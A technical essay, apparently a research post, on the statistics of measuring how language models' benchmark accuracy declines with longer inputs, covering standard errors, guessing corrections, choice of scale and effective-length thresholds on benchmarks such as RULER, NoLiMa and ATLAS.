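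Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in their overall figures by averaging the scores before dividing, but tasks with high base scores then dominate the result. In the example above, we can learn almost nothing about the weak task from the change of −7.6%. That seems right when the weak task provides so little information, but it means that an overall LongScore doesn't describe all the tasks equally. The figures that show LongScore for each task separately don't use this averaging, so they still have the problem.

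### Using the same items for both scores

The calculations so far apply to scores from different items. If two models answer the same items, they tend to miss the same ones, so some of the noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the gap falls by twice the covariance between the scores, which measures how much they vary together.

When items are marked right or wrong, only those on which two models disagree contribute to the gap between their scores. Suppose one model gets 16 of 100 items right and another gets 12, with nine in common. Then seven items are answered correctly by only the first model, and three by only the second. The gap is 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. The gap still isn't convincing, but pairing makes the estimate more precise without any extra items.

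Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that developers publish the paired standard errors, because readers cannot work them out from two averages. One of Miller's worked examples contains an error. If two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a half, but Miller gives a third. Miller then uses the resulting variance, which is too large, to estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. The correct variance gives about 727.

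Pairing also reduces the standard error of retention if the evaluator keeps the question and evidence fixed and changes only the padding. The formula for the standard error then has an additional term, −2 × covariance/(S × B), inside the square root. If results on the short and long versions of an item correlate at 0.5, the standard error in the earlier example falls from 24 points to 17 at a base score of 20%, and from 36 to 26 at a base score of 10%. These errors are still too large to compare models with such low base scores.

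### Items that share a source

Ten questions about the same novel can also provide less information than ten unrelated questions, because a model that handles the novel badly may miss all ten. Treating the questions as independent makes the estimated standard error too small.

The size of the problem depends on the number of items per source, k, and on how similar a model's results are within a source. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two items from the same source are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always give the same result. The variance of the score is then larger by a factor of

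1 + (k − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. The standard deviation was 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. A standard 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time.

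The correlation was about 0.74, so the formula predicts that the spread would grow by a factor of 2.8. It grew by a factor of 3.5 on the held-out test data. The main reason for the difference is that the 100-template samples each included a large share of the available templates, so they varied less than the formula assumes. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

Sources matter much less in some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the typical correlation between tasks from the same repository was about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

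DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's analysis, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the benchmark was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

NoLiMa's 7,540 tests at each context length consist of 58 questions repeated 130 times each. If the correlation between tests of the same question were 0.1, the 7,540 tests would be equivalent to about 540 independent tests, and at 0.5 they would be equivalent to about 115. Estimating the correlation requires the item-level results, not just the total number of tests.

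Running the same item several times creates a similar problem. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, answering every question a second time cuts the variance of the score by a third. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half with about the same amount of computation. The evaluator should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error across questions.

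A cluster bootstrap can handle shared sources and paired items together. It draws whole sources at random, with replacement, and recalculates the base score, long score and retention each time. The spread of the results gives an interval. The method works badly with few sources. In Qiu's ten-template samples, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time, and with tasks from only two repositories, 53% of the time. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other questions, or from earlier models' results, and widening the ordinary interval to match.

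The mix of tasks also needs to stay the same at every length. Qiu found that scores on a maths benchmark varied almost three times as much when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one draw to the next as when it was fixed.

### Scores close to zero

The simple interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score is unreliable when the score is very low. If a model gets 0 of 100 items right, the calculated standard error is zero, as if the model's true accuracy were certainly zero. If it gets 2 right, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although accuracy can't be negative.

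The simple 95% interval can also be unreliable at less extreme scores. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often this interval contains the true value. With 100 items, it does so 95.2% of the time if the true accuracy is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. The number of correct answers must be a whole number, so a tiny change in true accuracy can mean that the interval calculated from a fairly common score no longer contains it. Adding items doesn't always help. At a true accuracy of 0.5%, the interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time with 591 items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

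*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same weakness in simulated language-model benchmarks. With 100 items and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the simple 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Miller recommends these intervals in general, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against them for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Both agree that the simple method works with thousands of items, so their disagreement matters mainly for small benchmarks, which include most long-context tasks.

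Bowyer et al. and Brown et al. both recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. It contains the true accuracies that are compatible with the result, judging each by the standard error it would produce. For 0 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, and for 2 correct, from 0.6% to 7.0%. Standard statistical software includes it, so there is little reason to use the simple interval for a weak model.

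Ratios need more care, because the delta method can give impossible values when scores are low. If a model gets 4 of 100 short items right and 3 of 100 long ones, its measured retention is 75%, and the delta method gives a 95% interval of −35% to 185%, even though retention cannot be negative. Fieller's older method includes every retention θ for which S − θB is close enough to zero to be explained by chance. In this example, its interval runs from slightly below zero to about 1,900%. If the base score were any lower, the interval would have no upper limit, because the data could not rule out a true base score of zero.

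Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. They use it for differences between models and for odds ratios, and it extends easily to retention. The evaluator draws thousands of plausible pairs of base and long scores, divides the long score by the base score in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the ratios. For this model, the interval is roughly 20% to 300%. It is narrower than Fieller's partly because the starting assumption makes extremely low base scores unlikely. The Bayesian method seems the most practical of the three, but the upper limit of its interval depends a good deal on that assumption. By all three methods, 75% is almost meaningless as an estimate of how much of its accuracy this model keeps on long inputs.

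The cluster bootstrap also has a problem when few short answers are correct. If only 4 of 100 independent items are correct, nearly 2% of the redrawn samples will contain none, and retention will be undefined in those samples.

### A benchmark with small enough errors

Long-context comparisons can still be fairly precise. In ATLAS, which compares 26 models on 6,438 items, Huang and colleagues report a 95% interval for every overall score. Most intervals extend 1 to 2 points on either side of the score. They compare this with gaps of 5 to 16 points, which they say drive the changes in ranking when the maximum length goes from 128k to a million tokens.

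Most tasks in ATLAS have only about 100 items per length, so a single score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The overall scores are much more precise because they combine seven tasks at up to eight lengths with two further tests. However, the average over lengths gives more weight to the wider gaps between long lengths, so eight lengths reduce the noise only about as much as four equally weighted ones would.

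Huang and colleagues carry the uncertainty through each step of the calculation. They correct for items that share the same text, which occur in two components, then combine the errors across lengths and tasks. The final score is a harmonic mean of three category scores, which penalises a model for being weak in any category, and they estimate its error with the delta method. In 100,000 simulations per model, the resulting intervals were within half a percent of the right width. The simulations assumed that the errors in the category scores were correct, so they support only the last step.

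The intervals confirm some of the changes in ranking but not others. GPT-5.2 falls from fourth place at up to 128k tokens to eighth at up to a million. Its score at the longer range is 58.2, which is more than 4 points, and over four standard errors, below GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 3 models. But it is only 0.9 points, less than one standard error, below DeepSeek-V4-Pro in seventh place. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in fourth and fifth place, are practically tied at 63.2 and 63.1.

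The change at the top is also less certain than Huang and colleagues imply by writing that the rank changes "are not artifacts of noise". Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.7 points at up to 128k tokens, about 0.7 standard errors. Claude leads by 2.0 points at up to a million tokens, about two standard errors. Claude is probably better at the longer range, but Gemini's lead at the shorter one could be due to chance. All the models answered the same items, so a paired analysis might settle the question.

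ATLAS also has enough data to measure relative decline well. If each model's two scores were independent, the 95% intervals would extend about 3 points on either side of the losses, which are 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7. The real intervals should be narrower because the scores share many items. GLM-4.7 starts from a score of only 40, so a model's decline can be measurable without a very high starting score, as long as both scores are based on enough items.

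## Telling an effect of length from an effect of the scale

Testing more items reduces random error, but some errors in measuring decline remain however many items are tested. Guessing hides part of a weak model's loss, and scores near 100% hide differences in ability. Which model looks more fragile can depend on whether the decline is measured in points or as a percentage of the short-input score. Models also solve different items on short inputs, so their declines may come from different questions.

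### Guessing can make a weak model look robust

Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. Suppose a model scores 27% on short questions of this kind and 25% on long ones. It has lost its entire advantage over guessing, but its relative decline is only 7%, smaller than that of any model in the main 100-LongBench comparison.

If a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, its score is k + (1 − k)c. The share it knows is therefore (score − c)/(1 − c). When we divide the share known on long inputs by the share known on short ones, 1 − c cancels:

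corrected retention = (S − c)/(B − c)

For the model above, this is 0/2, or zero. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) use the same kind of correction to compare question formats. The first sets chance at a third for questions with three options and a half for those with two. The second notes that a corrected score of zero means chance, one means perfect, and a negative score means worse than chance.

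The correction can be large even for models that score well above chance. The table shows the correction applied to the MMLU results of Du and colleagues, who padded the four-option questions with 30,000 tokens of essays.

| MMLU | Base score (%) | Long score (%) | Retention (%) | Corrected retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 | 39.0 | 61.7 | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 33.8 | 62.5 | 30.2 |

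Both models seem to keep over 60% of their ability, but the corrected figure is only about a third. The correction also swaps their order. However, with about 1,000 items, the corrected gap is less than one standard error, so we can't tell which model kept more.

The bias is worse with two options. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) reports accuracy of about 50 to 53% on long inputs when models sort tweets into two classes. If the two answers are equally common, a model that falls from 90% to 52% has a retention of 58%, but a corrected retention of 5% after subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both scores.

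The formula assumes that a model still picks an option when it doesn't know the answer. In the whitespace experiment of Du and colleagues, Claude's score fell from 82.2 to 14.6, a doubtful result that gives a corrected retention of −18%. If the result is right, many of Claude's answers were probably unusable. An evaluator can correct for this by scoring each unusable answer as c, the average score for a guess. When models can answer some questions from memory, c should be the measured score without the document, though this is only approximate if a model relies less on memory when it has a text to read.

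Correcting for guessing also increases the noise, because B − c is smaller than B. With 100 four-option items at each length and a true corrected retention of 80%, the standard error is about 7 points at a base score of 90%, 26 at 50%, 61 at 35% and 283 at 27%. If the measured base score is 25%, the ratio is undefined. So although the correction removes the bias from guessing, the result is too noisy to compare models when one of them barely beats chance on short inputs.

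### Points, ratios and log-odds

Even when guessing doesn't affect scores, an evaluator can measure a decline in at least three reasonable ways. One is to subtract the long score from the base score, which gives the loss in percentage points. Another, used by LongScore, is to take the ratio of the two scores. A third is to calculate the change in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

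The table shows what a loss of one log-odds unit looks like on the other two scales.

| Base score (%) | Long score (%) | Points lost | Relative decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 97.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 90 | 76.8 | 13.2 | 15 |
| 50 | 26.9 | 23.1 | 46 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 58 |

A model that starts at 20% looks far more fragile than one that starts at 90% if we measure the drop in score as a ratio, slightly less fragile if we measure it in points, and equally fragile if we measure it in log-odds.

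This affects real rankings. Take two models from the RULER results that Yang and colleagues reprint, at 4k and 128k tokens:

| RULER | Base score (%) | Long score (%) | Points lost | Relative decline (%) | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 77.3 | 16.0 | 17.1 | 1.41 |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 65.0 | 17.3 | 21.0 | 0.92 |

LWM declines more than Yi by ratio but less in log-odds. If we treat RULER's 6,500 items per length as independent, the difference between their declines is nearly four standard errors by ratio and about seven in log-odds, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. Testing more items would make us more certain of both results but wouldn't resolve the contradiction between them.

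The ratio also depends on whether we count right answers or wrong ones. Yi's error rate more than triples, from 6.7% to 22.7%, while LWM's nearly doubles, from 17.7% to 35.0%, so Yi is the more fragile model by the ratio of error rates. Log-odds avoid this problem because swapping right and wrong changes only the sign.

Some comparisons come out the same on every scale that rises with the score. If the model with the higher base score ends up with the lower long-context score, it has declined more on any such scale. On RULER, for example, Llama 3.1 70B starts above Yi and ends below it, so Llama declines more. It makes sense to look for these reversals first, since they show which model declined more without requiring us to justify a choice of scale.

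A narrowing gap between models' scores is much weaker evidence of a difference in robustness to length than a change in their ranking. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), the spread in accuracy between models shrinks as the preceding conversation gets longer, but their ranking doesn't change. This doesn't show that the weaker models are more robust, because the gap narrows even when models lose the same proportion of their scores. For example, two models that start at 75% and 50% and each lose 12% of their score end at 66% and 44%, so the gap falls from 25 points to 22.

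### What would justify each scale

Points are the best scale for someone who has to live with the mistakes. A loss of 10 points means 10 more wrong answers per hundred, whatever the base score. But they are a poor measure of tolerance for length when base scores differ, because a weak model has fewer points to lose. In the essay-padding experiment of Du and colleagues, Mistral 7B fell from 34.8% to zero on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.3% to 9.7%. Llama lost 13 more points, but Mistral lost everything. (The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so an evaluator who wanted to use that scale would have to adjust the scores first, and the size of Mistral's loss would depend on the adjustment.)

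The ratio makes sense if length affects only whether the model finds the evidence. Suppose a model always finds the evidence on a short input and finds it with probability r on a long one, and then solves the task with probability B. If the two steps are independent, the long score is B × r, and dividing by B gives r. This is plausible for a simple retrieval task. It fits less well with Du and colleagues' finding that accuracy drops even when the model can recite the evidence, since length then seems to impair the second step too. The independence assumption also fails if the evidence is harder to find for harder questions.

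Log-odds make sense if length reduces a model's ability, or equivalently raises every item's difficulty, by a fixed amount. Many statistical models of exams set the log-odds of a correct answer equal to ability minus difficulty. A fixed drop in ability then lowers scores only slightly on items that are very easy or very hard for the model, and much more on those in between. This formula applies to individual items, and if their difficulty varies, the log-odds of the average score fall by less than ability does. The scale also exaggerates small differences near the top. A fall from 99% to 98% is as large in log-odds as a fall from 50% to 33%, but on a 100-item test the first is a difference of one answer.

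The shape of the decline can help to choose a scale. If each additional stretch of text removes the same share of the remaining score, the curve is exponential and the ratio is a natural measure. A roughly S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 100% suggests log-odds. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro tables of simulated physics measurements at increasing resolution, which made the input longer. They divided its scores by the score at the lowest resolution and fitted exponential curves to the decline, but they also cite earlier work that proposed log-linear and S-shaped curves. These three shapes are hard to tell apart over a short range. They also noticed a soft floor of about 0.1 out of 1 on their easiest type of question, which distorts the ratio in the same way as guessing.

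It seems best to report the plain scores alongside all three measures, and to say that one model tolerates length better only if the measures agree or there is a specific reason to prefer one measure. Qin and colleagues, for instance, model scores in log-odds but also report results in points, and check that their main findings about length hold on both scales.

### Percentage change in medical trials

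Medical researchers face a similar choice when they measure pain or blood pressure before and after a treatment. *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome* (Vickers, 2001) compared four methods on a hypothetical pain trial with 100 patients. The average score started at 50 in both groups and ended at 50 in the control group and 45 in the treated group. The table shows how often each method detected the effect at different correlations between patients' scores before and after treatment.

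| Method | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage change | 45% | 67% | 97% |
| Change in points | 51% | 71% | 98% |
| Final score only | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| ANCOVA | 72% | 82% | 99% |

Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) predicts each final score from the starting score and the treatment, so the data determine how much weight the starting score gets. It did best throughout. Percentage change did worse than change in points at every correlation, and it was sensitive to the spread of scores. When Vickers doubled both the spread and the treatment effect, the detection rate for percentage change at a correlation of 0.5 fell to 33%, while the other methods did as well as before.

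This simulation favours change in points, because the treatment lowered every score by the same number of points on average. Vickers therefore repeated it with a treatment that lowered scores by an average of 10%. Change in points still gave the stronger result about 65% of the time.

Vickers concludes that researchers should not use percentage change in statistical analysis. That doesn't rule out LongScore, because the method Vickers argues against calculates a percentage for each patient and then averages the percentages. The benchmark equivalent is to calculate retention for each item or task and average the results, which has the problems we saw earlier. Vickers doesn't object to dividing one average by another at the end, as Yang and colleagues do for their overall figures.

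*Alternatives to Percentage Change* (2021) describes using the logarithm of the ratio to average relative changes. A fall from 80 to 40 and a rise back to 80 are −50% and +100%, which average to +25%, but their log ratios are −0.69 and +0.69, which average to zero. At a single length, the log ratio ranks models exactly as retention does, so it doesn't help with the choice of scale.

ANCOVA could work for a benchmark with dozens of models. An evaluator would fit a line to long scores plotted against base scores, then look for models that do better than others with similar base scores. This method has two problems that are less serious in a clinical trial. Strong and weak models differ in many ways besides their base scores, whereas random assignment makes groups of patients similar on average. Noise in the base scores also flattens the line, which makes strong models look more tolerant of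 length than they are.

*Analysis of Paired Observations*, a set of notes from biostatisticians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, recommends choosing a scale on which the size of the change depends as little as possible on the starting value. The notes suggest plotting each change against the average of the two scores, because an error in the starting score would affect both axes of a plot against that score alone. If there is a trend, they recommend trying logarithms, which amounts to using the ratio. This rule is less decisive for language models because better models may really handle length better, in which case a scale that removed the trend would hide a real difference.

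### Differences hidden at the ceiling

Many benchmark designers want base scores near 100% so that they can attribute later failures to length. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that almost all models are near-perfect at 2k tokens on every task except one that the researchers deliberately made harder. High base scores are good for showing that length causes failures, but they are less useful for comparing how well models tolerate length, because two models with the same near-perfect score may differ greatly in how far their ability exceeds what the task requires.

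Suppose model A has log-odds of 5 on a short task and model B has log-odds of 8. Their true scores are 99.3% and 99.97%, so they will look about the same on 100 items. If a long input lowers both log-odds by 5, A falls to 50% and B to 95%. Length affected both models equally, but B seems to tolerate it far better since B started higher. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help, because the evaluator can't measure the base scores precisely enough. Distinguishing 99.3% from 99.97% takes more than a thousand items, all with correct answer keys.

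Answer keys are often flawed, so the highest achievable score can be well below 100%. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed 7 of the 80 questions it sampled from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several linked facts. One removed question asked which county borders another, but its key listed only one of several correct answers.

The same researchers show that two models with similar high scores can differ widely on harder questions. They rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added chains of plausible facts that lead to wrong answers. On the original questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 88.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max scored 86.1. On the rewritten ones, they scored about 83.5 and 68.5, so the gap grew from 2.6 points to about 15. The rewritten questions test resistance to misleading facts as well as general ability, so the high original scores were not hiding all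 of this gap. But if the researchers had added the misleading facts as part of a longer input, readers could easily have mistaken Qwen's larger drop for a weakness with length.

Scores that stay near the ceiling at every length are also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues find that when the maximum length rises from 128k to a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score falls from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt stays high, at 98.3. Length may do little harm to that ability, or the tasks may be so easy that the model does well despite the harm. A harder short version of the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

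### Models that solve different items

A weak model usually solves only the easier questions, while a strong model also solves some harder ones, so their retention scores cover different sets of questions.

A weak model and a strong model might take a test with 40 easy items, 50 hard items, and 10 items that neither can solve. On short inputs, the weak model solves the 40 easy items, and the strong model solves all 90 easy and hard items. On long inputs, the weak model solves 30 easy items, so it retains 75% of its short-input score. The strong model solves 36 easy items and 25 hard ones, so it retains 68%. The strong model looks more fragile by this measure, even though it retains 90% of the easy items and the weak model retains 75%.

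The obvious remedy is to compare models only on items that both solve when the input is short. This restriction may have little effect. Tao and colleagues made a similar check for a different purpose. They measured how much more often a model failed on rewritten questions than on the original ones when a needed fact was missing. The difference was 66 to 69 points, and it changed by about one point when they included only questions that the model had solved in both versions.

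### Scoring only the items solved at short length

Restricting the score to items a model solved at short length is also appealing because the model can't lose an ability it never had. But this can make performance appear to decline with length when it doesn't, because some of the short successes were luck and may not be repeated at longer lengths.

A model that always solves 40 of 100 short items, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the other 20 will get about 60 right. If we rerun those 60 at the same length, it will get only about 50 right, an apparent decline of 17%. A weaker model that always solves 10 items and solves 40 half the time will get about 30 right, then about 20 of those 30, a decline of 33%. A model that guesses every answer on a four-option test will appear to lose 75%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It makes weak models look fragile when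 we score only the solved items, even though guessing makes them look robust when we score all the items.

An experiment by Tao and colleagues shows the difference between the two methods. They removed a random fifth of the text for 100 questions from LongBench v2. Of the answers that had been right with the full text, 8 to 13% became wrong, depending on the model. Overall accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points, because other answers went from wrong to right.

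Guessing could explain much of this. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73% with the full text. If it answered 64% of the questions without guessing and guessed on the rest, about 9 of every 73 correct answers were lucky. If it guessed again, it would get about 7 of those 9 wrong, a loss of 9% of the solved items, compared with the 12.8% that Tao and colleagues measured. The real contribution is probably smaller, since a model may repeat the same guess.

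Their control experiments show a similar effect when the missing text is irrelevant. After background passages were deleted, the models failed 2 to 3% of the original MuSiQue questions they had solved before, and 7 to 10% of the harder, rewritten ones. This doesn't undermine their main result, because deleting a needed passage made the models fail about 94% of the rewritten questions they had solved. But a false loss of 7 to 10% could easily decide a comparison between two long-context models.

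An evaluator can remove this false decline by selecting items on one run and measuring the base score on another:

1. Run all the items at the short length and select those the model gets right.
2. Run the selected items again at the short length, and use this as the base score.
3. Run them at the long length and divide by the new base score.

In the first example, the model would get about 50 of the 60 selected items right on the second short run. If length had no effect, it would also get about 50 right on long inputs, so retention would correctly be 100%. VUMC likewise advises medical studies that use a measurement to decide which patients to enrol to take a second baseline before measuring change.

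The second run must be set up so that a lucky guess can come out wrong. A model set to give its most likely answer every time will usually repeat its lucky guesses, so the evaluator should reshuffle the options or vary the short filler text. Requiring two or three correct answers for selection reduces the number of items selected by luck but doesn't eliminate them, so a fresh base score is still necessary. On multiple-choice items, both fresh scores also need the correction for guessing.

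When comparing two models, the evaluator should select the items that both get right on the first run. Most of these will be easy, because the weaker model also solved them, so the stronger model may still score at its ceiling. There may also be very few of them. If the weaker model has a base score of 10%, only about 10 items remain from a test of 100.

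## Setting a minimum base score

Yang and colleagues accept that LongScore needs fairly strong base ability, but they don't give a minimum score. RULER and NoLiMa do have numerical thresholds, but these are for calculating effective length, the longest tested input length at which a model's score stays above the threshold. Of the two, only RULER's threshold excludes weak models.

### Two rules for effective length

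Hsieh and colleagues use a threshold of 85.6% for every model on RULER. Llama 2 7B got this score at 4k tokens, the full length of its context window. They chose the threshold in 2024, and RULER's online results table still uses it for models released in 2025. For NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues set each model's threshold at 85% of its own base score. The table below applies both rules to the RULER scores that Yang and colleagues reprint, with the 4k score as the base.

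| RULER, % correct | Base | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | Effective length, fixed 85.6% | Effective length, 85% of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 | 64k | 64k |
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 | 32k | 64k |
| Phi-3 medium | 93.3 | 91.1 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 46.1 | 32k | 32k |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 73.7 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | under 4k | 16k |

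Llama and Phi-3 have the same effective length under the fixed and relative rules. Yi's is one step longer under the relative rule, and LWM goes from having no effective length to having one of 16k. Unlike the relative rule, the fixed rule requires a model to be competent at the task, because a model that scores below 85.6% on short inputs has almost no chance of passing on longer ones.

Under the relative rule, a weak model can get the same effective length as a much stronger one. LongAlpaca 13B, another model in the RULER results, has a base score of 60.6, so its threshold is 51.5. It scores 56.6 at 16k and 43.6 at 32k, which gives it an effective length of 16k. Mistral 7B has the same effective length under this rule, but it answers 87.2% of the items correctly at 16k, compared with 56.6% for LongAlpaca.

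The fixed rule is flawed in a different way because it allows strong models to decline more than weak ones. Llama 3.1 70B can lose 11% of its base score before it drops below 85.6%, while EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, with a base score of 87.0, can lose less than 2%. A short effective length may therefore mean that a model handles length badly, or only that its base score was close to the threshold. On NoLiMa, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an effective length of 4k by the relative rule, but RULER's threshold would put it under 1k because it scores 85.4 at 1k. Llama 3.1 70B would rank higher, with an effective length of 1k, although Claude scores higher at 4k (77.6 against 71.2).

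A fixed threshold taken from one test also has little meaning on another. NVIDIA's *Long-context*, a documentation page, lists example scores for *RULERv2*, a successor to RULER with tasks of increasing difficulty. With the 8k score as the base, the relative rule gives Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning an effective length of 512k and GPT-4.1 256k. A fixed threshold of 85.6% reverses their order, giving Gemini 32k and GPT-4.1 128k. Gemini scores 85.5% at both 64k and 128k, just 0.1 points below the threshold. The threshold was Llama 2's score on the original RULER, and there is no reason to think it marks good performance on RULERv2.

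Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) also use fixed thresholds in *BABILong*. They call accuracy above 85% satisfactory and accuracy below 30% a complete failure, though they note in a footnote that this definition is not universal and should suit the task. With no padding, only 23 of their 34 models reached 85% on any of the three main tasks, so the other 11 have no effective length by this rule.

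Five entries in the online RULER table from Hsieh and colleagues don't match the stated threshold for effective length. For example, the table gives Qwen3-4B an effective length of 64k, but its score there is 77.8. Qwen3-14B is credited with 128k for a score of 85.1, while a Llama 3 70B variant from GradientAI is credited with only 16k even though it scores 85.4 at 32k. The scores for all five entries come from other papers, which may explain the inconsistency. Recalculating effective lengths from the scores is safer than copying them from the table.

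### How the base and the task change the result

Under the relative rule, the threshold depends on how the evaluator defines the base. Modarressi and colleagues take Jamba 1.5 Mini's base score on NoLiMa from inputs of 250 to 1k tokens. That score is 92.4, so the threshold is 78.6 (78.5 from the rounded base score). Jamba scores 76.3 at 1k, so its effective length is under 1k. If the 1k score were the base, the threshold would be 64.9 and the effective length would be 4k, because Jamba scores 70.8 at 4k and 62.2 at 8k.

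The same change would increase the effective length of 7 of the 13 models in the main NoLiMa results and reduce it for none. Jamba and Command R+ would move from the bottom group to a tie for second place behind GPT-4o. A much smaller change, lowering the base score by 2.7 points, would have given Jamba an effective length of 1k. Taking the best of three short-context scores could inflate the base score by nearly that much.

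The choice of task can matter even more. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), the developer's report on the model, gives Jamba 1.5 Mini a "confirmed effective length of 256K tokens" on RULER, at least 256 times its effective length on NoLiMa. The different threshold rules don't explain this gap, because under either rule Jamba's effective length is below 1k on NoLiMa and it passes at 128k on RULER. NoLiMa is much harder at length because the question and the relevant sentence share almost no words. A reported effective length therefore needs to include the task, the threshold and the definition of the base.

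It also leaves out what happens beyond the threshold. Phi-3 medium has a longer effective length than LWM under both rules, but at 128k it keeps 49% of its base score, while LWM keeps 79%.

The relative rule measures tolerance for length better, as long as the base score is high enough. The evaluator can check for a minimum base score separately, before calculating retention or effective length.

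### A minimum based on precision

Part of this minimum follows from the size of the random error. Suppose the true base accuracy is B and the evaluator measures it on n independent items. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by B, is √((1 − B)/(nB)). To keep it at or below some limit r, we need

(1 − B)/(nB) ≤ r²

Multiplying both sides by nB gives 1 − B ≤ nr²B, so

B ≥ 1/(1 + nr²)

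If r is 10%, the minimum base score is 50% with 100 items, 17% with 500 and 11% with 800. When the minimum score is low, reaching it takes a little under 100 correct short answers, regardless of the number of items.

Guessing raises the minimum because only the part of the score above chance reflects ability. If guessing gives a score of c, the standard error has to be at most r(B − c). Writing k for nr² and solving for B gives

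B ≥ (1 + 2kc + √(1 + 4kc(1 − c))) / (2(1 + k))

With c = 0, this reduces to the first formula. The table gives the minimum for r = 10%.

| Independent short items | No guessing (%) | Four options (%) | Two options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 71 | 85 |
| 500 | 17 | 47 | 70 |
| 800 | 11 | 42 | 67 |

The evaluator has to choose r, but 10% is about the loosest limit that makes sense. Suppose two models keep 80% and 60% of their base scores, and their long scores have no noise. If each base score has a relative standard error of 10%, the difference in retention is only about two standard errors, and any noise in the long scores would reduce that number. With r = 5%, the difference would be about four standard errors, but the minimum base score with 100 items and no guessing would rise from 50% to 80%.

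A model can meet this minimum even if its long-context score is too noisy to use. At a base score of 50%, reliably distinguishing 80% retention from 60% takes about 549 items at each length, but the precision rule requires only 100 short items.

### Counting items that aren't independent

The n in these formulas is the number of independent items. If items share a source or repeat a question, the evaluator should first reduce n to allow for the correlation between their results.

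The correction can greatly raise the minimum. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so about 5,200 questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones. For r = 10%, the correction raises the minimum base score from 2%, ignoring guessing, to 43%.

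Running the same questions again doesn't help much either. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs of the same items on a programming benchmark. At those values, running 100 items ten times each gives about as much information as running 105 to 158 independent items once. The minimum base score is then 39 to 49%, compared with 9% if the evaluator counts all 1,000 runs as separate items.

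NoLiMa's 7,540 tests at one length would put the minimum base score at about 1% if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only about 115 independent tests, and the minimum would be 47%. All the models that Modarressi and colleagues tested are above both minimums, since the lowest base score among them is 73.6%. A model with a base score of 20% would be above only the first.

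An evaluator with item-level results from earlier models can estimate the correlation before running anything. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that three earlier submissions were nearly as good as ten for predicting how much shared sources would increase a typical new submission's error. But the correlation varied a lot between submissions, so it is worth estimating again from the new model's results.

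### Three tests for each task

Precision isn't enough by itself. With enough items, an evaluator can measure a base score of 4% very precisely, but the model still fails 96% of the short items. I​t therefore makes sense to require three things of a base score:

1. It is clearly above chance.
2. It is precise enough.
3. It is high enough that length can explain most of the failures on long inputs.

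For the first test, the lower end of the 95% interval should be above the score a model can get by guessing or by answering without the document, whichever is higher. On 100 four-option questions, a model needs at least 34 correct answers to meet this requirement.

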